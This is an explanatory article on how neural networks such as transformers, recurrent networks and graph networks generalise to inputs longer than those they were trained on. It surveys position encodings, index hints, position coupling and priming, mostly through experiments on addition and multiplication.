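# Out-of-distribution generalisation by neural networks: when a learned procedure works on larger inputs than it was trained on

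## What it means for a learned procedure to work on larger inputs

Length generalisation is the ability of a neural network to solve longer instances of a task than any in its training data. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, describe an experiment in which models with up to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were trained to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, trained a single-layer network on sums of up to 30 digits, and it got more than 95 per cent of 200-digit sums fully correct. Researchers call this ability size generalisation when the inputs are graphs, which grow by gaining nodes and edges.

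Generalising to larger inputs is useful because long examples are scarce and can be hard to train on and label. The computation needed to train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can grow with the square of the input length. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020) note in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* that labelling large graphs for an optimisation problem may mean first solving large, hard instances of it. Success on longer inputs is also evidence about what a network has learned. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, treat it as a sign that the network has found an algorithm for the task rather than shortcuts tied to particular lengths.

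### Testing on longer inputs

Researchers test a network in-distribution by drawing new inputs the same way they drew the training inputs, and out-of-distribution by drawing them differently, which here mainly means making them larger. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses a typical protocol, in which the networks train on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and the out-of-distribution test uses lengths of 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 60. A network that solves unfamiliar 12-digit sums has generalised in-distribution, but it must solve sums of 20 digits or more to show length generalisation.

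Most of the experiments on arithmetic and similar tasks use exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is correct. This is a strict measure for long outputs. If a network gets each digit right 99 per cent of the time, independently, it gets a whole 200-digit sum right only about 13 per cent of the time. To get the whole sum right 95 per cent of the time, it needs about 99.97 per cent accuracy per digit. Scores that count each symbol separately are much higher and are not directly comparable with exact-match scores.

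The generalisable length is the longest input at which accuracy stays above a stated threshold. Cho and colleagues set the threshold at 95 per cent for the median exact-match accuracy of several training runs. By that standard, their networks reached 70 digits after training on sums of up to 10 digits, and 135 after training on up to 20. A high median shows that training usually finds a general solution. Some other groups report their best run, which shows only that training can find one.

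Ordinary text has no single correct continuation, so exact match does not apply. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) instead use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. They count a model as generalising if its perplexity at positions beyond the training length never rises above its lowest value within that length.

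### Why short examples leave the rule open

Suppose a learner receives all 62 binary strings of one to five symbols, each labelled "yes" if it contains an even number of 1s and "no" otherwise. This is the parity rule. A zero-two-four rule, which labels a string "yes" only if it contains zero, two or four 1s, fits the data equally well, because none of the 62 strings is long enough to contain six 1s. At length six the two rules disagree about one string, 111111, which is a "yes" under the parity rule and a "no" under the zero-two-four rule. The number of strings they disagree about grows quickly at greater lengths.

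| String length | Number of strings | Strings on which the rules disagree | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 62 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 256 | 25% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 519,252 | 49.5% |

More examples of the same lengths would not help, because the learner already has all of them. The zero-two-four rule is also not the only alternative to parity. The 64 strings of length six can be labelled in 2⁶⁴ ways, all consistent with the training data. If a learner learns parity rather than another rule, the reason must therefore lie in which rules its design can express and which of the rules that fit the data its training procedure tends to reach.

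Restricting the learner can determine which rule it picks. A machine with two internal states computes parity by reading the string in order and switching state at each 1. The zero-two-four rule needs six states, one for each count from zero to four and one for "five or more". If a designer allows only two-state machines, parity is the only rule that fits the 62 strings, and the learner is right at every length. But the restriction helps only if it suits the task. If the labels had come from the zero-two-four rule, the same learner would still have picked parity, and it would have made errors from length six onwards.

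Henry and colleagues prove that if two transformers of a simplified kind, which store numbers to a fixed precision, agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. Agreement only on shorter strings does not guarantee this. The required length depends on the size of the networks, the precision and the alphabet. Theorists call the length needed to single out a function in a class its length complexity.

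Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) state the difficulty in general form in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*. A learner approximates the true function f by choosing a function g that minimises average error on inputs of length up to N. In the idealised setting, it has the exact training distribution, as if it had unlimited examples. It generalises to a longer length M if the average error of g on inputs of length M is at most some small ε. But if the error of g exceeds ε on even one string of length M, the learner fails on the distribution that puts all its probability on that string. It would still have chosen the same g, because the distribution of short inputs is unchanged. The learner therefore generalises to every distribution of length-M inputs only if g matches f to within ε on every string of that length.

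This worst-case argument does not show that a learner will fail on ordinary long inputs. If the learner has learned the zero-two-four rule, it scores zero on a test consisting only of 111111, but 98 per cent on random strings of length six. A claim of length generalisation must therefore state how the long inputs are drawn. Some theorists avoid the problem by proving, under suitable assumptions, that the learner finds f exactly. Golowich and colleagues think this is too strong a requirement, since real transformers make mistakes on contrived inputs, so they make assumptions about the distribution of long inputs instead.

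### Three factors and the idea of explicit structure

Many rules can fit the training data. Which one a network learns, and whether it holds at larger sizes, depends on three things. One is the structural prior (also called an inductive bias), an assumption about the task that the designer builds into the network, its position labels or its input format. The limit to two-state machines is a very strong prior of this kind.

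The training sample also matters, particularly the training-length distribution, which is how often each input length occurs and how long the longest input is. In the parity example, a single labelled copy of 111111 would rule out the zero-two-four rule. Only one random string in 64 would do so at length six, against one in four at length ten. Henry and colleagues derive the same pattern for their simplified transformers and conclude that lengthening the examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. The addition experiments that Yang and colleagues recount suggest the same. Models trained on 30-digit sums generalised to 60 digits, but past a certain amount, extra data made little difference.

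A task has explicit structure when there is a known rule for which parts of the input matter to each part of the output, which a designer can build into the network. Addition is the clearest example. The hundreds digit of a sum depends on the two hundreds digits and the carry from the tens, and the same rule applies to every column, however long the sum is. Cho and colleagues built this rule into their network by giving digits in the same column the same position label, a technique they call position coupling.

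For ordinary text, there is no known rule for determining in advance which earlier words matter to a prediction. A word near the end of a long document may depend on a name from the first page, or on nothing beyond the current sentence. Golowich and colleagues offer evidence that accurate predictions often need only a small number of earlier words, but this evidence does not identify which ones. Cho and colleagues restricted their work to tasks with explicit structure and left ordinary text as an open problem.

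### How three kinds of network take inputs of any size

A network may accept a large input without being able to solve it. In *On Transferring Transferability*, Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe one fixed set of parameters as defining a sequence of functions, one for each input size. Training on small inputs tests only the first few functions, and the rest follow from how the architecture reuses its parameters.

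A transformer represents each token (a word, part of a word, or single symbol) as a list of numbers, or vector. Each layer applies an operation called attention, in which every position computes a score for each position it may draw on, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the vectors at those positions. If position t has score sₜ, its weight is exp(sₜ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the available positions, so the weights add up to one. The same parameters produce the scores at every position, so a longer input adds more terms to the average. In transformers that generate text, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and the network writes its answer one token at a time.

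A recurrent network reads its input in order and carries a fixed-size memory, its state. At step t it computes a new state from the old one and the current token, hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), with the same F at every step. Parity suits this design because it needs only one bit of state. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, argue that the design favours learning a step that works at every length. A transformer can instead recompute its answer from the whole input, and in their experiments transformers tended to learn separate solutions for separate lengths. But Buitrago Ruiz and Gu studied recurrent language models whose predictions still deteriorate beyond the training length. They argue that this happens because long inputs drive the state to values that never arose in training. In one model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the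 values in the state had almost doubled by token 8,192.

A graph neural network keeps a vector for each node. In each layer, a node adds up its neighbours' vectors and combines the sum with its own vector: the new hᵥ is σ(A·hᵥ + B·Σhᵤ + b), where the sum runs over the neighbours u of node v, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and all nodes share A, B and b. To produce a single answer about the whole graph, the network adds up the final node vectors. For example, such a network can count the edges in a graph of any size. One layer can compute each node's number of neighbours, and half the total is the number of edges.

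Yet Yehudai and colleagues prove that networks with other parameter settings count the edges perfectly on small graphs but give arbitrarily wrong answers on graphs whose nodes have unfamiliar neighbourhoods. They also prove that a one-layer network trained from a random start on graphs with too little variety is certain to reach a solution that does not generalise. Unfamiliar neighbourhoods are common in larger graphs. For example, if every pair of nodes has the same fixed chance of an edge, doubling the number of nodes roughly doubles each node's number of neighbours.

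### Position encodings

Attention by itself does not depend on token order, because it computes an average, which is the same whatever the order of its terms. Designers therefore usually add a position encoding, which marks where each token is in the sequence. An absolute encoding adds a vector to each token according to its position. These vectors may be learned in training or computed from sines and cosines. A relative encoding makes the attention score depend on the distance between two tokens. One version applies a learned adjustment for each distance, and another, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors being compared by angles proportional to their positions, so that position affects the score only through the difference between the angles. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) describes rotary encoding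 as the industry standard for large language models.

A transformer can also work without any positional encoding. If each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, the fifth token averages over five terms and the sixth over six, so the network can use the number of terms to infer position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that such a network can recover absolute positions in its first layer and use relative ones in later layers. Cho and colleagues show that one layer is not enough. A one-layer network without an encoding must begin its answers to 653 + 049 and 356 + 049 with the same symbol, because the two questions contain the same symbols in a different order.

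*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) gives a proof of why learned absolute labels fail on longer inputs. Training changes a parameter according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in the parameter would affect the error. If no training input is longer than 16 tokens, the vector for position 17 is never used in training, so it has no effect on the error and its gradient is exactly zero at every step. The vector therefore holds no information about the task. It keeps its random initial values, or shrinks towards zero if the training procedure steadily shrinks all parameters.

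The accompanying experiment trained networks with one layer of attention on a very easy task, copying the token just before the last one. Training inputs were 8 to 16 tokens long, and guessing would give an accuracy of 0.05. Beyond length 16, the network with learned absolute position labels scored about 0.07, while the one with rotary encoding still scored 0.83 at length 48. Rotary encoding works here because "one place back" is the same relation at any length. Its accuracy still declines gradually because of what Singh and colleagues call dilution. If each of the other L − 1 positions gets on average a fraction r of the target's weight, the target's share of the attention is 1/(1 + (L − 1)r). With r = 0.02, that share falls from 77 per cent at length 16 to 52 per cent at length 48.

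A relative encoding still has to suit the task. In the same set-up, ALiBi, which biases attention towards nearby tokens, scored about 0.97 at length 48 when the target was one place back, but at most 0.13 when it was two places back.

Models can be trained on the position labels that longer inputs need without seeing longer inputs. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on inputs of up to 40 symbols, labelling the positions with random increasing numbers from a range up to 2,048, and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. Average accuracy over 15 tasks rose by 12 percentage points. With relative encodings, accuracy on string reversal rose from 58 to 95 per cent, but accuracy on binary addition rose only from 54 to 65 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Unfamiliar labels were clearly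 part of the problem, though not most of it for addition.

Experiments have given conflicting results about which position encoding is best. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained networks on ten tasks up to length 20 and tested them up to length 40. Networks with no encoding did best overall, while those with rotary or sine-and-cosine encodings did poorly. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports instead that networks with absolute encodings did better than networks with none. It attributes the conflict to a difference in training, since its networks were trained on every position label and those of Kazemnejad and colleagues only on the early ones.

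Nevermann and Gros removed that complication by keeping every input at 256 tokens and varying only how far a network had to copy. After training on distances of 15 to 25 tokens, every position encoding worked within that range. Outside it, networks with no encoding performed best and those with rotary encodings performed worst. The networks had seen all the position labels in training, so the loss of accuracy came from the new distances alone.

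## Adding long numbers when matching digits are marked

Long sums follow the same column-by-column rule as short ones. In 653 + 49, the units give 3 + 9 = 12, the tens 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 and the hundreds 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 702. Two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 can combine in only 200 ways, and all of them occur in short sums. A network that computes all 200 correctly can still fail on longer sums if it adds the wrong digits or loses the carry.

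Jelassi, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained networks on sums of up to 5 digits, and every network reached 100 per cent on new sums of that size. With absolute position labels, the best network solved 3.1 per cent of 6-digit sums and no sums of 10 digits or more. With relative encodings, the best results were 99.9 per cent at 10 digits and 98.3 per cent at 15, but only 21.3 per cent at 20. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that absolute labels failed because the networks were not trained on later positions.

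Jelassi and colleagues padded all numbers to a common length, so the two digits of a column were usually the same distance apart in short and long sums. This helped the relative encodings somewhat, but the results were still erratic. Enlarging an ordinary transformer cut its accuracy at 15 digits from 97 to 47 per cent, while enlarging one that reuses the same layer raised it from 31 to 98 per cent. The encodings did not work at all for multiplication, so the group added a few long examples to the training set, a method called priming.

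Later work suggests that finding the right digits is the main difficulty. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) examined the mistakes that networks trained on 10-digit sums made on 11-digit sums. The networks had often used a digit next to the one they should have added. When the researchers rewrote the sums so that the two digits of each column stood side by side, the errors moved to neighbouring places in the answer.

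### Reversed answers, zero-padding and index hints

A transformer that generates text writes its answer from left to right, so it normally has to begin with the leading digit. The 7 in 702 depends on a carry from the tens, which in turn depends on the units. In a 100-digit sum, the first digit can depend on all the columns after it. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) popularised writing the answer backwards, so 702 becomes 207. Each new digit then depends only on its own column and the carry from the previous one.

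Zero-padding makes both numbers the same length and the answer always one digit longer. With padding and a reversed answer, the example becomes 653 + 049 = 2070. The network no longer has to detect where the second number ends or whether the answer needs an extra digit.

Neither change marks which digits share a column. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) added this information with index hints, which are letters written in front of the digits. The example becomes a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = a0b7c0d2. After writing "b" in the answer, the network can look for the earlier copies of "b" and read the digits that follow them, 6 and 0. Transformers easily learn to look up an earlier copy of a symbol and read what came next. With these hints, transformers trained from scratch achieved strong length generalisation on addition for the first time.

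Zhou and colleagues combined index hints with reversed numbers and a relative encoding called FIRE. FIRE puts the distance between two tokens and the current position on a logarithmic scale, divides the first by the second, and applies a learned function to the ratio, which stays between 0 and 1 at every length. After training on sums of up to 40 digits, their best network solved over 98 per cent of 100-digit sums. Without the hints, every encoding they tried failed on longer sums, and some failed even on new 40-digit sums. But the hints double the length of the text, which can quadruple the time and memory needed for training, and the network has to write the hint letters as well as the digits.

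### Shared position labels

Position coupling supplies the same information without adding any text. Cho and colleagues give the digits of a column the same position label, as in this example with an arbitrary starting label of 6:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
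| Coupled label | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Under ordinary labelling, the two hundreds digits are four places apart here, but they would be 21 places apart if both numbers had 20 digits. With coupled labels, digits in the same column have the same label, however long the numbers are. The labels decrease by one with each digit of the reversed answer, so the next digit always belongs to the column with the next lower label.

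Suppose the network has written 2 and 0 and must now produce the 7. The 0 it just wrote is labelled 7, so the next digit is the sum of the digits labelled 6, which are 6 and 0, plus any carry from the tens. The tens digits of the two numbers, also labelled 7, are 5 and 4. They add up to 9, but the answer has a 0 there, so the tens column must have received a carry and reached 10. It therefore passes on a carry of 1, and the next digit is 6 + 1 = 7.

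In every column, if s is the sum of the two digits and d is the answer digit, then s − d is 0 or −1 when there is no outgoing carry, and 10 or 9 when there is one. The network can therefore work out each carry from the column's two digits and the answer digit it has already written, without tracing carries back through earlier columns. Cho and colleagues found attention patterns matching this method in a trained network with one layer and two attention heads, which are separate attention operations running in parallel. One head attended mainly to the two digits of the next column, and the other to the three digits of the current column.

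During training, the starting label is random, so even short sums train the network on the whole range of labels. The highest label sets a hard limit on the length of sum the network can accept. Random starts achieve little unless the labels also show which digits match. Networks that Cho and colleagues trained with random starts and ordinary consecutive labels did not generalise well to longer sums.

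The randomised positions of Ruoss and colleagues lack that second property. Their labels have random gaps, so two digits of the same column might be labelled 112 and 871 in one batch of examples and 40 and 300 in the next. The labels preserve the order of the digits but don't show which digits share a column, which may be why they helped so little with binary addition. When index hints marked the columns, Zhou and colleagues found that randomised positions improved results with FIRE but made another relative encoding much worse. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) replaces the random whole numbers with values from a continuous range.

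McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, independently arrived at almost the same idea as position coupling and called it Abacus embeddings. They reverse all three numbers and leave out the padding, so the example becomes 356 + 94 = 207. They label each digit by its position in its own number, giving 1, 2, 3 for the first number, 1, 2 for the second and 1, 2, 3 for the answer. Because the units come first, digits in the same column get the same label even when the numbers differ in length. During training, they shift all the labels by the same random amount.

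### How far the networks generalise

Training on longer sums helps models add longer numbers with both index hints and position coupling, but the size of the gain differs greatly between the two methods. Zhou and colleagues tested up to 100 digits and reported their best runs, while Cho and colleagues tested up to 200 digits and required a median accuracy above 95 per cent.

| Longest sums in training | Longest sums solved with index hints and FIRE | Longest sums solved with position coupling |
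|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 (test limit) |
| 40 digits | 100 (test limit) | 200 (test limit) |

Position coupling generalises much further than index hints, even though the comparison favours index hints by setting their best run against position coupling's median. Cho and colleagues also tested their own implementation of index hints, because the original code was unavailable. After training on up to 30 digits, those networks generalised no further than 50 digits and failed completely from 70.

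In a separate experiment with sums of up to 500 digits, training on up to 40 or 80 digits was not enough, but training on up to 160 digits gave strong results at 500. That is about three times the longest training length, compared with almost seven times in the experiments with shorter sums. Shared labels reduce the need for long training examples but do not eliminate it.

Training produces many successive versions of a network, and Cho and colleagues kept the one with the lowest error on 200-digit sums. This makes their 200-digit result somewhat less impressive, even though the networks never trained on such sums. Accuracy on long sums can change a good deal during training, and someone with no long examples could not choose a version this way.

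McLeish and colleagues trained 16-layer networks on sums of up to 20 digits and reached accuracies of up to 99 per cent at 100 digits. Standard networks averaged 92.9 per cent across all test sums longer than those in training, up to 100 digits. Repeating some of the layers and feeding the input in again at each layer raised this to 99.1 per cent. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) also repeats layers, adding more repetitions for longer sums. The networks of McLeish and colleagues worked up to about 120 digits, which is roughly the highest label used in training, where shifts went up to 100 and answers had up to 21 digits.

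Rotary encoding can also use coupled labels. A 12-layer network with ordinary rotary encoding failed as soon as sums exceeded its training limit of 40 digits. When Cho and colleagues based the rotations on coupled labels, the same kind of network generalised to 100 digits. The method also works for copying and reversing strings, where networks trained on up to 40 symbols remained nearly perfect at 300.

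Cho and colleagues also extended the labels to two dimensions. In their task, the network receives a board of mines and writes the number of neighbouring mines in each empty cell. After training on boards 5 to 9 cells wide, it was over 98 per cent accurate at a width of 12 and almost 90 per cent at 14. These results required rows and columns to share one table of label vectors, because with separate tables the network generalised only to a width of 10. The group has no clear explanation for the difference.

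### Sampling lengths and carries

The choice of training sums matters too. If a program picks numbers uniformly from all those with up to 30 digits, 90 per cent of them have exactly 30 digits and only one in a thousand has 27 or fewer, so the training data contains very few short sums. Cho and colleagues therefore choose each of the two numbers separately, first picking a length from 1 to 30 digits with equal probability and then picking a random number of that length. McLeish and colleagues likewise give every pair of lengths equal weight.

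Even when sums are balanced by length, long carries are rare if the digits are random. A carry passes through a column whose two digits add up to 9, as in the tens column of 653 + 49. Only one column in ten adds up to 9, so a new carry has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the next three columns. Sums such as 9,999,999 + 1, in which a single carry crosses the whole number, almost never occur.

Random test sums have the same weakness. In a 200-digit sum, about 90 columns start a carry by themselves, and on average nine of those carries cross at least one further column, so a network that ignored such crossings would fail almost every test. But only about one sum in 110 contains a carry that crosses four or more columns, so a network that failed on all of those sums could still score 99 per cent. High accuracy on random sums shows that the network handles short carries, but testing long ones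 would require sums chosen for the purpose.

The evidence is mixed on whether carries need special treatment in training. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* compared ways of choosing 10,000 training examples for 3-digit addition. On sums with three carries, accuracy was 95.9 per cent when the examples were balanced by length and 98.2 per cent when they were balanced by number of carries. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), which studies multiplication, also increases the share of examples with many carries because they are rare under random sampling. But Zhou and colleagues found that errors were about equally common with and without carries, and they kept simple random sampling.

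These findings may be compatible. Zhou and colleagues compared errors with carries to errors without, and most chains of carries in random sums are short. Their networks also wrote answers in reverse, so they did not have to work out a chain of carries in advance. When the group used the normal order, accuracy with FIRE fell beyond 60 digits, and they suspect carries were the reason.

### What a single layer can compute

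Cho and colleagues prove that a network with one layer and two attention heads can do addition if the labels are coupled. If each token's vector has d entries, with d at least 21, the network can add numbers of up to 2ᵏ − 2 digits, where k is (d − 17)/2 rounded down. A 37-entry vector is enough for 1,022 digits, and a 57-entry vector is enough for more than a million. Adding two entries about doubles the maximum length, roughly because each extra yes-or-no entry in a label doubles the number of distinct labels.

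The proof uses parameters constructed by hand for a transformer without the usual normalisation steps. It shows that a solution exists, but not whether training will find it. The trained network has similar attention patterns, which is some evidence that training can find such a solution. For any fixed vector size, the construction can only add numbers up to a certain length.

A single layer without position information, by contrast, cannot tell apart questions that contain the same symbols in a different order. Cho and colleagues calculated that the exact-match accuracy of such a network can be at most 6.2 per cent for 3-digit sums, 1 per cent for 4-digit sums and 0.13 per cent for 5-digit sums. Reversing the answer or adding index hints does not remove this limit, but the limit does not apply to networks with more layers.

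### Depth, format and random seeds

Adding layers does not improve position coupling. After training on up to 30 digits, networks with one to five layers performed about equally well on longer sums, while the median six-layer network did slightly worse. The best six-layer runs were still nearly perfect at 200 digits, so networks of that depth can learn the right solution. Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper networks are more likely to learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

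The effect of the input format also depends on depth, and a format that simplifies the task seems to help shallow networks most. One-layer networks needed both zero-padding and reversal for near-perfect results. If no numbers were reversed, their accuracy dropped a little even at the training lengths. Six-layer networks did better than one-layer ones when either padding or reversal was missing, presumably because they could learn the more complicated procedure this requires. They did slightly worse than one-layer networks when both were used.

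Reversing the answer does not guarantee that a network learns the columns in the order people add them. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained six-layer networks without column labels to add four numbers below 1,000. With both normal and reversed answers, the networks learned the leading digit first and the units digit last, and training was faster with the normal order. The group attributes this to correlations in the data. A large hundreds digit in one number makes a large total more likely, whereas the units digit of one number, taken alone, does not help predict the units digit of the total.

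To test this explanation, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of each answer with a random one. The networks then failed to learn the lower digits, even though the correct procedure for those digits never uses the thousands digit. These experiments show that networks may not learn the simple procedure that a format makes available, but they do not measure length generalisation, because all the numbers were short.

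Random choices in training can matter as much as the design. Zhou and colleagues trained ten networks with FIRE and index hints on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial parameters. All ten had almost no training error and were perfect on new sums of the training lengths, but some were nearly perfect at 100 digits while others failed completely at 90. In a second experiment, they combined three sets of initial parameters with five orderings of the data. Results varied widely between orderings, although some initial parameters gave good results with almost any ordering.

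Ordinary validation on short sums could not have distinguished these networks. Larger networks were not more reliable: one with 5 million parameters reached 80 per cent accuracy at 100 digits, outperforming one with 268 million. Steadily shrinking the parameters during training made success slightly more likely. Zhou and colleagues excluded two runs that had failed almost entirely and found that more than 90 per cent of the remaining wrong 100-digit answers had just one wrong digit. Most networks had therefore learned something close to the correct procedure, but exact-match accuracy does not show this because it counts an answer with a single wrong digit as a failure.

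The high medians over eight runs show that position coupling reduces this variation, but the six-layer results suggest that some remains. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) describes transformers as extending arithmetic to two to three times the training length, with high but imperfect accuracy. Transformers with shared labels have exceeded that range on two-number addition, though their accuracy is still imperfect.

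### Sums of many numbers

An addition problem can grow by including more numbers as well as longer ones. To find the units digit of 57 + 48 + 96, a network has to combine three digits, and with 30 numbers it has to combine 30. Cho, Cha and colleagues avoid combining so many digits at once in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) by having the network write out running totals. In normal digit order, these are 000, 057, 105 and 201. Each total after 000 is the sum of only two numbers, the previous total and the next number in the question.

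Each digit now needs two labels. The first marks its column, as before. Each number in the question has the same second label as the running total the network must add it to, so 48 shares its second label with the total 057. Together, the labels identify the digits needed at each step, and the number of digits needed stays the same however many numbers the question contains.

The networks trained on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. Without running totals, they scored almost zero on anything larger, whichever position encoding they used. Running totals extended the range to only about 13 numbers of 12 digits with FIRE or no position encoding, but to 30 numbers of 30 digits with both labels. For every combination of sizes up to that limit, median accuracy was at least 90 per cent for two-layer networks and at least 67.8 per cent for six-layer networks.

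The largest of these problems requires 1,023 correct symbols in a row, including the running totals. A score of 90 per cent therefore corresponds to about 99.99 per cent accuracy per symbol, if errors are independent. Cho and colleagues also prove that one layer with four heads is enough, using vectors whose size grows only with the logarithms of the digit count and of how many numbers are added. In practice, one-layer networks with four heads did well, while those with two heads handled more numbers but not longer ones.

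This success depends on someone knowing the procedure in advance and deciding which intermediate results to write and which digits should share a label. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that these choices still rely heavily on intuition.

### Learning the alignment or the carry

Lee (2025), in *Position as Probability*, argues that hand-made labels fail once the pattern they describe changes. His network, PRISM, keeps a probability distribution over possible positions and learns when to move it forwards, move it backwards or reset it. Trained to write out additions of up to 10 digits step by step, it generalised to more than 30 digits without index hints. Position coupling generalises to longer additions from the same training length, but it requires the designer to specify which digits match. Golowich and colleagues keep coupled labels but train a network to predict them.

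In *Rational Transductors*, Mohri (2026) instead adds a small recurrent component to a transformer to remember the carry. The component's state is a list of numbers updated at each step by hₜ = M(xₜ)·hₜ₋₁, where the current token xₜ selects the matrix M. For addition, the state has four numbers, and every matrix has non-negative entries and columns that each sum to one. The sum of the state therefore stays constant, and a carry need not fade however far it travels.

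A state of two numbers is enough to illustrate the principle, with (1, 0) meaning "no carry" and (0, 1) meaning "carry". If a column's digits add up to more than 9, its matrix should turn either state into (0, 1). If they add up to less than 9, the matrix should turn either state into (1, 0), and if they add up to exactly 9, it should leave the state unchanged. The sum 653 + 49 uses all three matrices. The units add up to 12 and set the carry, the tens add up to 9 and keep it, and the hundreds add up to 6, so adding the carry there produces no new one and the state returns to (1, 0).

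Mohri trained the network on sums of 10 to 40 digits, without any position encoding. In all five training runs, it then solved every test sum up to 1,000 digits, which is 25 times the longest training length and much further than coupled labels have reached. But its alignment problem is easier, because the input already brings the two digits of each column together. The input must do this because four numbers can store a carry but not a row of digits for later use. In the other experiments, coupled labels are used to match the digits.

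The standard transformer in Mohri's comparison scored zero at 100 digits. It used learned absolute labels, so its failure is unsurprising. Mohri did not test his network against position coupling or Abacus embeddings.

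## Multiplying long numbers after seeing a few long examples

Multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, whereas addition combines each digit only with the one in the same position, which a label can mark. To find 653 × 49 column by column, a person starts with 3 × 9 = 27, writes 7 and carries 2. The tens column contains two products, 5 × 9 and 3 × 4, which come to 59 with the carry. The hundreds column contains 6 × 9 and 5 × 4, which come to 79 with the carry of 5. The thousands column contains only 6 × 4, which comes to 31 with the carry of 7, so the answer is 31,997. When both numbers get longer, the middle columns contain more products and the carries grow.

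Jelassi and colleagues found that relative position encodings let networks trained on 5-digit sums add 15-digit numbers, but the encodings failed for multiplication. They trained networks to multiply numbers of up to 5 digits by numbers of up to 3 digits. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent at that size and zero when the first number had 6 digits, whichever encoding the networks used. Even when the second number had one digit, the best network solved only 12.2 per cent of products when the first number had 6 digits and none when it had 7.

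The group did not isolate the cause, but it may be that multiplication combines digits at varying distances. Padding kept matching digits in a sum a mostly constant distance apart, but in a product, the 9 of 49 must be combined with the 3, the 5 and the 6, each at a different distance. A longer first number adds distances that the network never had to use in training.

Results on related questions fit this explanation. The last two digits of a product depend only on the last two digits of each number, and a network with a relative encoding computed them with perfect accuracy for numbers of 5 to 35 digits. The remainder after dividing the product by 101 depends on every digit, and accuracy on that task fell from 99 per cent at 5 digits to 2.5 per cent at 10.

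### Adding a few long examples to the training set

Jelassi and colleagues solved the problem with priming, which puts the long examples in the training set from the start. When 50 of the 5,000 examples had a 35-digit first number, the network reached almost 100 per cent accuracy on both 5-digit by 3-digit and 35-digit by 3-digit products. With fewer than 25 long examples, it failed on the long products. It learned the short products within a few hundred thousand examples, counting repeats, but needed about 7.5 million, or 1,500 passes through the training set, to learn the long ones.

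The network received more long data than the figure of 50 suggests. Each example is a fixed first number, and the group describes drawing a new second number each time during training. Over 1,500 passes, the 50 long numbers would therefore appear in 75,000 products, tens of thousands of them different.

The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the network on short products first and then on long ones alone. This took 1,000 long examples, 20 times as many as priming, and afterwards the network could no longer multiply 5-digit numbers, a loss known as catastrophic forgetting. The second stage includes no short examples to correct the network when its accuracy on them declines. Priming avoids this by mixing both lengths throughout training.

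The number of long examples needed for 90 per cent accuracy at 35 digits grew roughly with the logarithm of the training-set size:

| Training examples | Long examples needed | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 70 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

Each tenfold increase in the training set requires only 30 to 40 more long examples. The number needed also depends on the target length, as reaching 6 digits took only 10 examples. Absolute position labels also worked with priming, but needed about ten times as many long examples as relative encodings.

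Priming has also worked outside arithmetic, though it needed more of the larger examples. *Reconstructing conformal field theoretical compositions with Transformers* (2026) trained networks to identify the simple physical theories that make up a composite one. The networks were trained on 3 million composites below a certain size and tested on larger ones. Accuracy was 82.9 per cent without priming, 85.4 per cent with 300 larger examples and 97.0 per cent with 30,000. Extrapolating the multiplication results to 3 million training examples would suggest that about 150 larger examples were enough for 90 per cent accuracy, so those results do not carry over to every task.

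### Whether priming is still extrapolation

A primed network has trained on a few examples of the target length, so its success at that length is not length generalisation in the strict sense. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*.

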